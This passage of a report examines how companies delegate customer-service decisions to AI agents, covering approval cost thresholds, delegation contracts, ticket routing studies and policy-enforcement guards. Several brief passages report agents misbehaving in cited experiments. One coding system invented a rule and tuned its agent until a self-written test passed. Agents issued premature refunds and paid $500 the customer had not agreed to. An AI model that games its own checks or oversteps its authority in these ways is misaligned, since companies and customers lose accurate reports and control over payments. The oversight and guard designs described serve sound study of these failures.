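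Approval is cheaper when pL > c + p(1 − d)L, which simplifies to L > c/(p·d). If the AI agent is wrong in 5% of cases (p), reviewers catch 80% of its errors (d) and a review costs $4 (c), the break-even loss is $4/(0.05 × 0.8), or $100. This would justify the $100 limit in the headphones policy.

The limit changes quickly with the error rate:

| Error probability p | Break-even loss, with d = 80% and c = $4 |
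|---|---|
| 1% | $500 |
| 2% | $250 |
| 5% | $100 |
| 10% | $50 |
| 20% | $25 |

The break-even loss also depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch. If they catch only 40%, it doubles to $200 at p = 5%. If they approve everything without reading it, d is zero and the company pays $4 for a review that catches no errors.

L should include only the loss that prior approval would prevent and later correction would not. A misrouted ticket may waste a few minutes, while a refund to a stranger may lose the full amount. The formula leaves out the customer's wait for approval and the reviewer's mistakes. If reviewers wrongly block 1% of correct decisions, at a cost of $80 each, that adds about 76 cents per case and raises the break-even loss from $100 to $119.

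Using a single average error rate, p, for all cases can lead to the wrong policy, because errors tend to cluster in hard cases. Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 refund decisions, 50 of them wrong, and each error costs $80. Approval would cost $4 per case and save an average of $3.20, so it seems not to be worthwhile.

But suppose 900 of those cases are simple and contain 9 errors, while the other 100 are hard and contain 41. Requiring approval only for the hard cases would cost $400 and prevent about $2,600 in losses. The break-even loss is about $12 for the hard cases and $500 for the simple ones, so the average of $100 is far off for both.

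This only helps if the company can recognise a hard case before the decision. The airline tests by Rabanser and colleagues showed that an AI agent's confidence is a weak guide. Holmström suggests more concrete warning signs, including contradictory records, repeated contact about the same issue, and any mention of hardship or fraud. For the headphones, the company could add any message that might describe either a fault or a change of mind.

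The formula also counts each error separately. If an AI agent wrongly refuses every fault claim after day 30, a reviewer who notices the pattern in the third case can prevent hundreds of later errors. The first reviews of a new type of decision are therefore worth much more than p·d·L. A company has good reason to require prior approval at first, even for small amounts, and to relax that requirement once reviewers stop finding new kinds of mistake.

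### Why competence at one step does not justify authority over the next

Holmström argues that an AI agent's success at one step of a workflow is weak evidence that it will succeed at the next, because AI ability is uneven across tasks that look alike. An agent that has answered thousands of order-status questions almost perfectly may therefore handle refunds badly, even though both tasks involve the same customers, records and screen.

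In a field experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to management consultants. The model made the consultants faster and improved their work on some tasks, but made their answers less accurate on another. Holmström extends this finding to customer billing. Explaining a fee and waiving it can happen in the same window, but waiving it requires a judgement about exceptions and commits the company to losing money.

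Holmström's second argument in the article is that "capability is not authority". Tests can show that an AI agent writes sensible fee waivers, but someone who will answer for the result has to decide whether the company is willing to be bound by them.

The first argument is less convincing now, because GPT-4 is several generations old and a company can test its own AI agent on refund cases. If the agent does well on them, its uneven performance on other tasks is no reason to keep it from handling refunds. The second argument applies however good the model is, so a person still has to grant the new authority deliberately.

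A company can easily end up letting an AI agent speak for it without ever formally deciding to. Employees might begin by editing the agent's drafts. To save time, somebody then adds a button that sends a draft with one click, and later sets the software to send "routine" replies automatically.

Holmström's remedy is a **delegation contract**, an internal record of what a given AI agent may do in a given workflow. The contract has no legal force. In the billing example, the agent may send a standard reply about an invoice's status and update a routing code. It may not waive fees, change payment terms, close hardship complaints or make legal statements. Before sending anything, the agent needs the invoice record, the account status, an approved help article and a match in the ledger.

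The contract also names an accountable manager and states who can suspend the AI agent's authority. The company must review the contract after a change to the model, prompt, policy or data, or if human representatives start overruling the agent unusually often. Holmström considers a capable AI agent without such a contract the most hazardous combination, because its good results encourage the company to expand its use before anyone has set limits.

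A one-page delegation contract would be enough for the headphones policy. The billing example is an illustration, and Holmström has no data on whether companies with delegation contracts make fewer mistakes. The main reasons to write one are that it takes little work and forces someone to notice when the AI agent's authority grows.

### Conditions for legitimate delegation

A company could write a contract that is precise but unfair to its customers. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu proposes five conditions for legitimate delegation: authorisation, bounded scope, intelligible oversight, contestability and the preservation of practical human capacities.

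Mateescu writes about people who let an AI system act for them, such as by booking travel. In customer service, the company delegates but the customer bears many of the consequences, so the conditions need some adapting.

Authorisation means that someone has granted the power deliberately and can withdraw it. The $100 and $200 refund limits bound the scope of that power. Oversight is intelligible if a human representative can work out what the AI agent did, under which authority and why, without needing to understand the model's internals.

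Mateescu uses "contestability" to mean that the person who delegated a task can interrupt, revise or refuse what the system does. In customer service, the customer needs this ability too, because a company has little incentive to contest a refusal that saves it $80.

The company authorised its AI agent to apply the time limits, and the agent wrongly refused the headphones claim while staying within its scope. A reviewer could reconstruct exactly what happened, but only if someone chose to review the case. The customer's best protection is a message explaining that the company treated the request as a change of mind and giving a way to reach a person who can correct that.

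The last condition is that human representatives can still develop their skills. If the AI agent handles every simple fault claim, new representatives will never practise on them and may judge the difficult ones poorly. A company could keep sending a small share of simple cases to people, although this reduces the savings.

### Whether tight limits remove the benefit

Companies buy AI agents to save labour, but approvals, contracts and practice cases also take labour. Requiring approval for every decision would defeat the purpose. In the example with $80 errors, reviewing all 1,000 decisions would cost $4,000 and prevent only $3,200 in losses, and customers would have to wait.

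It is much weaker against limits aimed at the hard cases, because the AI agent still decides 900 of the 1,000 requests immediately. Even a very narrow role can help. *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes a 2024 experiment at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in which fewer than 10% of chats were eligible for the AI agent. Service still became faster overall, and customers gave higher ratings to the chats that people still handled.

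Mateescu's condition about human skill is the hardest to justify on cost, because its benefit comes later and is hard to measure. But meeting it can be inexpensive. If a person costs $10 more per case than the AI agent, sending 5% of simple cases to people adds 50 cents to the average cost of a simple case.

A company can also keep an AI agent's limits tight out of habit. Holmström proposes that the agent earn each level of authority through results and be able to lose it again. This requires the company to widen the agent's authority when the evidence supports it, as well as narrow it after an incident.

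### Klarna's return to human representatives

In February, Fortune (2024) reported that an AI agent at Klarna, a Swedish payments company, was handling two-thirds of customer service chats. Repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, the average conversation took two minutes instead of 11, and Klarna expected to gain $40 million in profit that year. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told CBS News that the agent was doing the work of about 700 full-time representatives, and that Klarna's human representatives worked for outside contractors.

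In May 2025, Siemiatkowski announced that Klarna was recruiting people so that customers could always reach a person. In a Bloomberg interview published in The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), he said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and had resulted in "lower quality". The recruitment pilot began with two people working remotely. Klarna hoped that such recruits would eventually replace the few thousand representatives it used through contractors.

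Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, described this as a reversal and blamed the lower quality on the AI approach. A week later, Siemiatkowski said such headlines were wrong. He told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the AI agent was handling 1.3 million requests a month, the work of about 800 people, and that its role was growing. It could now explain to customers why Klarna had turned them down for certain services, which it couldn't do at launch.

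Siemiatkowski's reasons for hiring are less clear than the coverage suggested. He followed his remark about quality with a promise to invest in human support, so he may have been criticising cheap outsourcing as much as the AI agent. Tuck School of Business attributes the change to AI agents' difficulty with nuanced conversations and complex problems. It also says Klarna scaled its AI system down, but Klarna's figures contradict this. The AI agent still handled two-thirds of chats in May 2025, and in November CXM (2025) reported that it was doing the work of 853 full-time representatives and had saved about $60 million.

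These figures don't measure how well the AI agent decides cases. Klarna reported to Kantrowitz the same 25% fall in repeat inquiries and the same two-minute average that it had announced 15 months earlier, so they may not have been new measurements. Fortune linked the fall in repeat inquiries to fewer errors, but repeat inquiries also fall when customers give up after being wrongly refused.

Klarna said it planned to divide the work by difficulty. In posts quoted in PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers ‘Human Connection’ Amid AI Adoption*, Siemiatkowski described an "always human" programme for complex problems and complaints. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* still counted Klarna among companies rehiring workers because AI had failed to deliver the expected results. Siemiatkowski had rejected much the same account in 2025.

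According to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*, Siemiatkowski expects Klarna's workforce to keep shrinking, from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, mostly because the company won't replace people who leave. But these figures count only employees, so they don't show how many people answer Klarna's customers through contractors.

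## Sorting and routing incoming tickets

These levels of authority depend on correct triage. If the software files the headphones customer's message under "change of mind", a rule that a person must approve any refusal of a fault claim won't apply to it.

Triage has to produce more than one label. The table shows five outputs for the headphones case and how they change if the customer adds that the headphones overheated and burned an ear.

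| Output | Headphones stopped working | Headphones burned the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Issue type | Fault claim | Fault claim |
| Urgency | Reply within a day | Reply now |
| Required skill | Refunds | Product safety |
| Risk flags | None | Injury, possible legal claim |
| Eligible for the AI agent | Yes | No |

Both columns have the same issue type, so a system that sorts only by issue type would send an injured customer to the refund queue. Eligibility also needs its own rule, like the one that limited Alibaba's AI agent.

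Issue types should be specific enough to act on. *RAILS* (2026), a method for grouping support tickets by topic, aims for labels from which a human representative can see what action to take, such as "Refund for Damaged Item" instead of "Order Issues". A more exact test is to check the written policy and give two requests separate types if different rules apply to them. For the headphones company, "Refund" is too broad because faults and changes of mind have different time limits.

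### Four ways to sort a ticket

**Fixed rules** send a ticket to a queue based on a menu choice, a form field or a keyword. They cost almost nothing and anyone can check them. They work best on structured information, as *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) illustrates. Of the tickets raised by monitoring software, 90.7% reached the right team at the first attempt, partly because the software put the name of the failing service in the title. Teams reassigned 14.3% of the tickets that people raised. Customers' messages are messier than both kinds of ticket, and a keyword rule for "return" would misfile the headphones claim.

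A company can sort tickets with a classifier trained on tickets that people have already labelled, or with a language model, which needs only a list of category names and preferably a description of each. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compares the two approaches on public collections of short requests. On questions about flights, a classifier with about 5,000 training examples was right 95.9% of the time, against 84.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that has since been superseded. On a broader collection with 150 categories, both were right about 89% of the time.

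The classifier answered in 2.4 milliseconds. The language model took about a second and cost 25 cents per thousand requests, but neither the delay nor the price matters much for a support ticket. How often the categories change matters more. A classifier trained on 75 categories scored zero on 75 new ones, because it can only output labels it has learned, while the language model scored about 94% on both sets. The language model also recognised 85.6% of requests that fitted no category, compared with 58.1% for the classifier.

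A company can combine a classifier with a language model. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), the classifier decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to the language model, which chooses among the classifier's top few candidates or answers that none of them fits.

**An AI agent that asks questions** can obtain facts that the first message left out. A customer who writes "no good any more" may mean that the product is broken or merely disappointing. The agent can ask which, while the other three methods rely on a guess. But every question takes the customer's time, and some customers will leave before answering.

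### A bank's triage agent

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that NatWest, a UK bank, built to handle reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. The agent classifies each case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive so that it reaches the right specialist team. A customer's first message often doesn't make the category clear. "There's £400 missing from my account" could refer to a stolen card, a payment that a criminal tricked the customer into making, or a purchase that a shop never delivered.

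The AI agent runs on an ordinary commercial language model with no extra training. Its prompt contains the bank's policies, the order of the questions and a list of things it must not do. It asks the questions, summarises the key facts and then classifies the case. A second AI agent looks for reasons to end the automated chat, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable, and if it finds one, directs the customer to a more suitable channel. Filters check messages in both directions.

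The bank had no labelled chats to test on, so the researchers built about 3,000 synthetic scenarios from old case records and phone transcripts, with a language model playing each customer. They compared the results with those of the bank's existing phone menu. In a separate test, the bank's experts chatted with the AI agent over three rounds.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy gain over the phone menu, synthetic customers | 20.0% (Claude Sonnet 3) to 30.6% (GPT-5) |
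| Accuracy gain over the phone menu, expert testers | 16.0% |
| Handover precision and recall | Each above 90% |
| Input filters, on hate speech and attempts to override instructions | Above 98% accurate |
| Output filters, on invented content | Above 95% accurate |
| Agreement of automated and human ratings, factual criteria | 79% to 92% |
| Agreement of automated and human ratings, empathy and frustration | About 60% |

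The accuracy gains are relative, and Atreya and colleagues give no absolute accuracy for either system. If the phone menu classified 60% of cases correctly, a 30.6% gain would bring that to about 78%. The menu's accuracy can't have been above about 77%, because the same gain would then put GPT-5's above 100%. A phone menu is also a weak baseline, since its follow-up questions are all scripted in advance. A trained human representative would have been a more informative comparison.

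The gain with expert testers was about half the gain with the best model and synthetic customers. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that simulated customers are easier to deal with than people, although the experts may also have tried harder cases. Atreya and colleagues describe the system as deployed but report no results from real customers.

Handover precision is the share of handovers that were appropriate, and recall is the share of necessary handovers that the system made. The researchers measured both with a set of trigger phrases. A frightened customer who never uses one of these phrases may be harder to detect.

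The automated ratings came from GPT-4.1, which answered yes or no to questions such as whether a conversation complied with policy. Two raters answering yes or no at random would agree half the time, so 60% agreement on empathy is little better than chance. The bank can use automated ratings to find factual errors, but it needs people to judge whether the AI agent treats distressed customers well.

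### Why another study found much lower accuracy

*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) also tested GPT-4.1, which did badly. It sent about 29% of customer-support tickets to the right one of 10 queues, and 39% to 41% of IT tickets to the right one of 8. Random guessing would have scored 10% and 12.5%. A simple classifier trained on weighted word counts scored 50% and 88%.

The conditions of the routing test probably explain the difference from the bank's results. GPT-4.1 saw each ticket once, couldn't ask questions, and had no solved examples, and each run covered only 200 tickets. The model is old, but its age can't explain the difference, because the bank got a 27.7% gain with the same model. Maiorano's study also tested the newer GPT-5.2, but only on document-search tasks.

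Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, tested eight language-model set-ups on tickets from the same public collection of 47,837 IT tickets. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5 with three examples per category, scored 48%, while a trained classifier scored 88% on the same tickets. The two studies agree, but this is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had used different data sets.

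Even a careful newcomer would get some of that data set's labels wrong. "Visual studio professional license" is labelled Access, and "weekend access and for the event" is labelled Hardware. A classifier can learn such labelling habits from 33,000 labelled tickets, but a language model can't infer them from the category names alone. Maiorano's first prompt also described each category, which didn't help much, but a short description may not capture a habit that nobody has written down.

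At the other extreme, *PolyRoute* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) tested language models and classifiers on choosing among just three departments, each with a one-line description. The labels were unusually clean because a language model wrote each message to fit a department, then assigned it a department again without seeing the label, and the researchers discarded the message if the two didn't match.

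| Data | Categories | Language model | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-support tickets (Maiorano) | 10 | 29% | 50% |
| IT tickets (Maiorano) | 8 | 39–41% | 88% |
| IT tickets, same collection (Gupta) | 8 | 48% | 88% |
| Flight questions (Rodrigues and Vas) | 26 | 84% | 96% |
| Requests to an assistant (Rodrigues and Vas) | 150 | 89% | 89% |
| Three departments (Khan and Kumar K S) | 3 | 97% | 97% |

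The number of categories explains little, since the models did well with 150 and badly with 8. Clear categories seem to matter more. A company can check its own by asking two people who have never worked with those queues to label 50 old tickets from the written definitions. If they can't reproduce the original labels, the definitions need revising before the company concludes that the model is at fault.

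### Urgent tickets and base rates

Because urgent tickets are rare, a detector that looks accurate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tickets are urgent, and a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It catches 90, misses 10, and raises 495 false alarms (5% of 9,900). Only about 15% of the 585 tickets it flags are urgent.

The detector is right about 95% of the time, but one that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time, so accuracy is not a useful measure here. The company should look at recall (90%) and precision (15%) separately.

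Whether 15% is good enough depends on the costs. Suppose a person needs $4 worth of time to look at a flagged ticket. The company could make the detector stricter, so that it finds 70% of urgent tickets and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| Setting | Tickets flagged | Urgent tickets missed | Total cost if a miss costs $200 | Total cost if a miss costs $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 585 | 10 | $4,340 | $2,540 |
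| Strict | 169 | 30 | $6,676 | $1,276 |

The loose setting flags 416 more tickets and finds 20 more urgent ones, so about 4.8% of the extra flags are correct. At $4 per look, the loose setting is worth using if a miss costs more than $4/0.048, or about $83. As with prior approval, the company should flag a ticket when its probability of being urgent exceeds the cost of a look divided by the cost of a miss. That threshold is 2% if a miss costs $200 and 20% if it costs $20, so many false alarms are justified to catch a burned ear but not to prevent a slightly late reply.

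*TickIt* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a live detector at ByteDance's cloud business that reads conversations between customers and human representatives and alerts the relevant specialists to problems such as system failures and serious complaints. Between August and December 2024, it processed 20,066 tickets and raised alerts on 2,012 of them. Specialists voted on 472 of these alerts, and about 81% of the votes were positive.

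This is far better than 15%, but serious tickets were also more common. If the votes are representative, at least 8% of ByteDance's tickets deserved an alert. At that base rate, the loose detector above would have a precision of about 61%.

The best version of the detector had a recall of 91% on 160 test tickets, all of which came from alerts that one of two versions of the system had already raised. The test therefore left out any urgent ticket that both versions missed. A company can find such misses by reading unflagged tickets, but this is slow because few of them are urgent (about one in 940 in the worked example). It is quicker to start with unflagged tickets that led to a complaint or that somebody later marked urgent.

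Liu and colleagues found that false alarms came from customers who exaggerated, and missed escalations from customers who described serious problems blandly. Their system runs again after every new message, which helps when a customer mentions the serious problem late. Tickets escalated by the system took 39% less time to fix than those escalated by people, but the two groups may have contained different problems.

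### When to leave a ticket to a person

A company can use the same reasoning to decide whether software should route a ticket or leave it to a human representative. Gupta assumes a loss of 0 for a correct route, 1 for human triage and 5 for a wrong route. If p is the probability that the route is right, automatic routing has an average loss of 5(1 − p), which is no more than the loss from human triage when p is at least 0.80.

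But when Gupta compared several thresholds on held-back tickets, a simple word-count classifier did best with a threshold of 0.60. This is because a classifier's score isn't necessarily a probability. This classifier was underconfident, and a score of 0.60 corresponded roughly to a true probability of 0.80. By Gupta's figures, it was right about 85% of the time on tickets it scored between 0.60 and 0.70, and about 73% of the time on those between 0.50 and 0.60. With the 0.60 threshold, it routed 70.5% of tickets automatically, and wrong routes fell from 15.3% of all tickets to 3.5%. The average cost fell by 38%.

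The language models had the opposite problem. GPT-4o-mini, when given examples, reported 100% confidence for every ticket and was right on 46%. Gupta could correct the average by replacing every score with 48%, but a score that never varies can't separate correct routes from wrong ones. At the break-even threshold, seven of the eight language-model set-ups left every ticket to a person. The eighth routed 19 out of 1,000, all correctly. The models were small and are now dated, so newer ones may do better, but a company should check before relying on a model's stated confidence.

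Agreement between models is sometimes a better signal. Gupta measured confidence by the share of the eight set-ups that chose the same category, and discrimination was between 0.59 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. This method requires the company to pay for eight answers per ticket.

In *Risk-Calibrated Intent Routing for Conversational AI via Signed Lexical Evidence*, Cheng, Yang and Lin (2026) start from an error target instead of costs. They count the classifier's errors at each possible threshold, using labelled requests it hasn't seen. From these counts, they calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, then choose the threshold that accepts the most requests while keeping that limit under 5%. On a collection of banking questions, the method accepted 89.6% of requests and misclassified 2.65% of those.

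The method guarantees its target only if future requests resemble the ones used to set the threshold. On another collection, the test requests were harder, and the error rate slightly exceeded 5% in eight of ten runs. A company therefore has to set its thresholds again when its products or customers change.

*SiriusHelper* (2026), a live support assistant for data platforms, also uses a threshold to route tickets it failed to resolve. It estimates the probability of each of nine common causes from the final actions on the ticket. If the probability of one cause exceeds 0.8, the software sends the ticket to the person responsible for that cause. Otherwise, a person investigates. The calculation assumes the actions are independent, so if two of them usually occur together, it counts the same evidence twice and overestimates the probability.

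*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from live use. At T-Tech, a technology company, one model proposes each step of a support case, including transfers to other staff, and a second model estimates the probability that a human representative would accept it. The software carries out a consequential step only if this probability is high enough. The researchers set the threshold so that people would accept a target share of the steps it carries out this way, for example 90%.

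In a week-long randomised comparison with about 15,500 customers per group, the system completed 45% of sessions without a representative. Representatives' active time per customer fell by 39%, with no significant change in how well they resolved cases. The company groups its traffic by issue and turns off automation only for the group where quality drops. This is sensible because a new product fault may disrupt the routing of one kind of request without affecting the rest.

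Representatives accepted 91.7% of suggested transfers, compared with 50.8% of suggested messages. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of correctness, because a busy representative may approve a transfer to the wrong team, and 37.2% of rejections were due to personal preference or optional steps.

### How misrouting arises and what reveals it

A customer may make several requests in one message. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants to cancel a medical appointment and book a new one, where the second request depends on the first. Software that gives each ticket only one label will lose one of these requests. If the headphones customer also asks to change the address on another order, the ticket may go to the refund queue and be closed once the $80 is paid, with the address unchanged. To detect this, someone should count the separate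 requests in a sample of tickets and calculate the share of requests, rather than tickets, that got an answer.

Categories can also overlap. Cheng and colleagues point out that the phrase "card payment" may appear in a question about a declined payment or about an unexpected fee. A confusion matrix counts how many tickets from each true category the software put in each category, which shows the pairs it mixes up. In seven of Gupta's eight language-model set-ups, the most common mistake was putting a ticket in "Miscellaneous". To find out whether better software would help, the company can have two people label the same tickets. If they disagree about the same pairs that the software mixes up, the company should merge those categories or define them better.

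Some messages leave out a fact needed to sort them. "Multiple instances have encountered errors" may be an emergency on one of ByteDance's products and routine on another, and the customer may not say which product they mean. Teams can detect this problem by measuring how often the correct label changes between the first message and the end of the conversation. If it changes often for one category, asking one question at the start of those conversations is probably worth the delay.

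New issue types appear when a product develops a new fault or a company changes its prices. A classifier will put such tickets in the nearest existing category, perhaps with high confidence. Testers can measure this by mixing in requests that fit no category and counting how many the classifier identifies as such. In live service, the company should track the share of tickets classified as fitting no category and read those tickets when the share rises. Both checks require "none of these" to be a permitted answer. *RAILS* instructs the model to assign a topic when in doubt, which suits its purpose of discovering topics but would hide unknown requests in a router.

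Average accuracy can hide large differences between languages and dialects. One multilingual classifier that Khan and Kumar K S tested was right on 77% of messages overall, but on 95% in Portuguese and 56% in Hindi. After further training on routing examples, its lowest score was 88%, for Bengali. The company should therefore report accuracy for each language, using enough tickets in each to make the figures reliable. Khan and Kumar K S had only about 27 messages per language, so a single error changed a score by almost four percentage points. NatWest's filters avoid the problem by blocking messages that aren't in English, but this means a fraud victim who writes in Polish can't get help this way.

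Customers write differently to software than to people. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) found that messages to human representatives at Amazon scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar than messages to a chatbot, though they were no more informative. A classifier trained on old chats with human representatives will therefore receive messages that differ in style from its training data. Adding both blunter and more formal versions of the training messages improved accuracy by 2.9%. Adapting to the blunt style alone lowered accuracy, as did rewriting customers' messages before classifying them. Testing the classifier on messages that customers sent to the AI agent will show how large the gap is.

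An agent is overconfident, or poorly calibrated, if it scores tickets at 90% confidence but routes only 70% of them correctly. In that case, the confidence threshold needs to change. The company should also check discrimination, which is how well the scores separate correct routings from incorrect ones. If discrimination is close to 0.5, the scores do little better than chance and no threshold can help.

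Tickets may bounce between teams. *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a research review, notes that one mistaken transfer can start a long chain of transfers while the customer waits. Engineers call each reassignment a transfer hop. The company can track the share of tickets with at least one hop, the average number of hops, and the time until a ticket reaches the team that resolves it. Some hops are legitimate, because a problem may need two teams.

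A low number of hops doesn't prove that routing is accurate, because the wrong team can keep a ticket and close it, as when the change-of-mind queue refuses the headphones claim. The recontact rate, the share of customers who come back about the same issue within a set period, includes these errors only if the customer persists. To find the rest, someone has to relabel a sample of closed tickets without seeing the original labels.

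## Making the AI agent follow written policy

Once the headphones claim reaches the right queue, the AI agent has to decide it under the company's rules. The headphones policy fits on half a page, but a real policy is usually longer and more scattered. Some of it may be in a handbook, some in old emails, and some only in the memories of experienced representatives. Someone has to collect these rules before software can enforce them.

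### Collecting the rules

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI coding systems can build a customer-service agent from the records a business might keep, such as handbooks, chat transcripts, fee spreadsheets and recorded calls. In some of the 53 tasks, a simulated client also knows 20 to 25 requirements that are not in the records. Simulated customers then test the finished agent.

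The best builder was Claude Opus 5, whose AI agents succeeded in 23.9% of conversations. Reference agents built by an expert succeeded in 82.2%, but the expert worked from the correct rules, so an ordinary team would probably score lower. Claude's agents succeeded in 72.8% of conversations for a shop, whose policy breaks down into 119 separate facts, and in 5.9% for a bank, whose policy breaks down into 2,969.

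The coding systems mostly searched the records by keyword instead of reading them. In the largest banking tasks, each opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files. They also asked the client four questions at most. One system searched three times for a memo that the records cited, then stopped looking. The client would have supplied the missing figure, $2,500, if asked. Builds scored 0.16 on average when the system asked no questions and 0.50 when it asked four or more, though the builds may have differed in other ways.

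Another system couldn't find a rule, so it invented one, wrote a test for it, and adjusted its AI agent until the test passed. A person who writes both the instructions and the tests could make the same mistake, though less deliberately.

Shi and colleagues made sure their records were consistent and included every rule, but a company can't count on either. Suppose the headphones company's website counts the 30 days from delivery, while a saved reply that representatives paste into chats counts them from purchase. Suppose also that two senior representatives have always let regular customers return things until day 35. An AI agent that has read all this may pick a different rule each time, and nobody will know that it had to choose.

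The policy's owner should make that choice once and write it down. An entry for this rule might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | A customer who has changed their mind may return an item up to day 30 after delivery |
| Exceptions | Faulty items have 12 months; a human representative may accept returns from regular customers until day 35 |
| Facts needed | Delivery date from the order record; reason from the customer |
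| If the reason is unclear | Ask whether the item works |
| Source | Returns handbook, section 2 |
| Owner and version | Returns manager; version 4, for items delivered from April 1 |

Exceptions belong beside the rule because an AI agent that reads only the rule will apply it to everybody. Each version of the rule needs a start date because a customer who writes in May might have received the item in March, when the old rule applied.

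### What a check needs to see

The next step is to work out how to check whether the AI agent followed each rule. Kang and colleagues did this for the three policies in τ²-bench. They could check some requirements from the tool call alone, such as a limit on how much data a phone customer may buy. For others, they needed the conversation or an earlier lookup, for example to check whether the customer had confirmed a change. The rest require steps in an order that depends on their results. For example, the AI agent must see that a phone bill has been paid before it tells the customer so. If it checks only afterwards, it has already broken the rule.

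| Policy | Tool call alone | Conversation or earlier lookup | Order that depends on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 14 | 27 | 2 |
| Shop | 0 | 27 | 1 |
| Phone company | 1 | 22 | 27 |

The headphones policy resembles the shop's. The $100 limit can be checked from the refund call, but the identity check, the delivery date and the $200 limit require a lookup. The customer's reason for returning the item appears only in the conversation.

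### Putting the policy in the prompt

The simplest arrangement is to put the whole policy in the system prompt. In the headphones case, the prompt then includes both time limits, and the AI agent should recognize that "no good any more" may describe a fault. If it misses this or skips the identity check, nothing outside the model will correct the error.

Putting the policy in the prompt works fairly well for some models and poorly for others. In the tests for *PolicyGuard*, with the airline policy in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on all four attempts for 72% of tasks, and GPT 5.4 did so for 46%.

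Policy length is part of the problem, at least for cheaper models. In *STAGE*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided policies into steps at BMO, a bank. At each step, they gave the model either the rules for that step or the entire policy, and kept everything else the same. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 92.5% of phone-support tasks in all three attempts when given only the current step's rules, but 70% when given the entire policy. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the share fell from 72.5% to 25%.

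### Retrieving the policy when needed

Retrieval keeps the prompt short by letting the AI agent look up rules as it needs them, but the agent can only follow the rules it finds. If it searches for "return" and the fault rule is in an article called "Warranty", it may miss that rule and refuse the headphones claim on day 34, even though it correctly applied every rule it read.

Finding the right text isn't enough either, as an experiment in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* shows. The experiment uses the service outage from the first section, where the AI agent must create a ticket, then offer an extension, then offer a credit. It may pay a refund only after the customer declines both.

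The experiment compared three set-ups for handling a customer who turned down an extension and demanded a refund. One gave a single AI agent all the tools, and another used a coordinator with specialist AI agents. The third was SKILDER, the authors' own system, in which the AI agent loads tools and instructions for one role at a time. Six models ran each set-up five times.

The AI agent retrieved the policy in all 30 runs of each set-up, but it recorded the required credit offer in only 20 runs with all the tools, 14 with specialists and 20 with SKILDER. The agent may have made some of the missing offers in words only. In a simpler version of the test, models sometimes described the extension to the customer without making the tool call that records it.

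A further test added a sequence rule to two of the set-ups, so software blocked the refund tool until the ticket and both offers were recorded.

| Set-up | Runs with a premature refund, of 30 | Runs completed correctly, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| All tools, no sequence rule | 9 | 20 |
| All tools, with the rule | 0 | 27 |
| Specialists, no rule | 18 | 9 |
| SKILDER, no rule | 5 | 25 |
| SKILDER, with the rule | 0 | 24 |

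The rule stopped every premature refund but didn't reliably help the AI agent complete the task. In 14 of the 20 runs where the rule blocked a refund, the agent went on to complete a valid one. The changes in the number of completed runs are small enough to be due to chance. The experiment used a simulated version of SKILDER's controls, so it doesn't measure how the live product performs.

Another test in the same work shows that a spending limit doesn't prevent wrong payments within the limit. A customer demanded $1,200 and the limit was $500. SKILDER let no refund above the limit through in 60 runs, but in nine of them the AI agent paid $500, even though the customer hadn't agreed to accept that amount instead. It should have paid nothing and escalated the request. Similarly, an AI agent with a $100 limit could respond to a valid $150 claim by paying $100. To prevent this, the software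 would have to compare the refund with the amount owed as well as with the limit.

### Guards on write actions

The sequence rule is a simple guard. The two main ways to build guards for a whole policy are to turn its rules into code and to have a second language model check each write action.

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, a system developed at IBM that takes the first approach. A language model matches each tool with the policy passages that apply to it, then writes examples of permitted and forbidden calls and turns them into tests. Finally, it writes the guard code and revises it until the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. A person can review both the matched passages and the code.

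That review is important because the best overall model found only 77% of the relevant passages in the airline policy, and did worse when the researchers added unrelated rules to the document. The best guard code passed an average of 82% of hand-written tests when it was based on passages that people had matched correctly, and 75% when the passages were matched automatically.

The guards still helped on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asked for something forbidden. The success rate rose from 45% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks solved in all ten attempts rose from 22.7% to 50%. Reminding the model of the policy before each action raised that share only to 27.3%.

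*PolicyGuard* uses another language model to check each write action the AI agent attempts. This model reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for the tool being called, then either lets the call through or blocks it and tells the AI agent what is missing.

In the headphones case, either kind of guard would run when the AI agent tried to refund $80. A guard that requires an identity check would block the refund if the agent had skipped the check. If the check had succeeded and the amounts were within the limits, the refund would go through.

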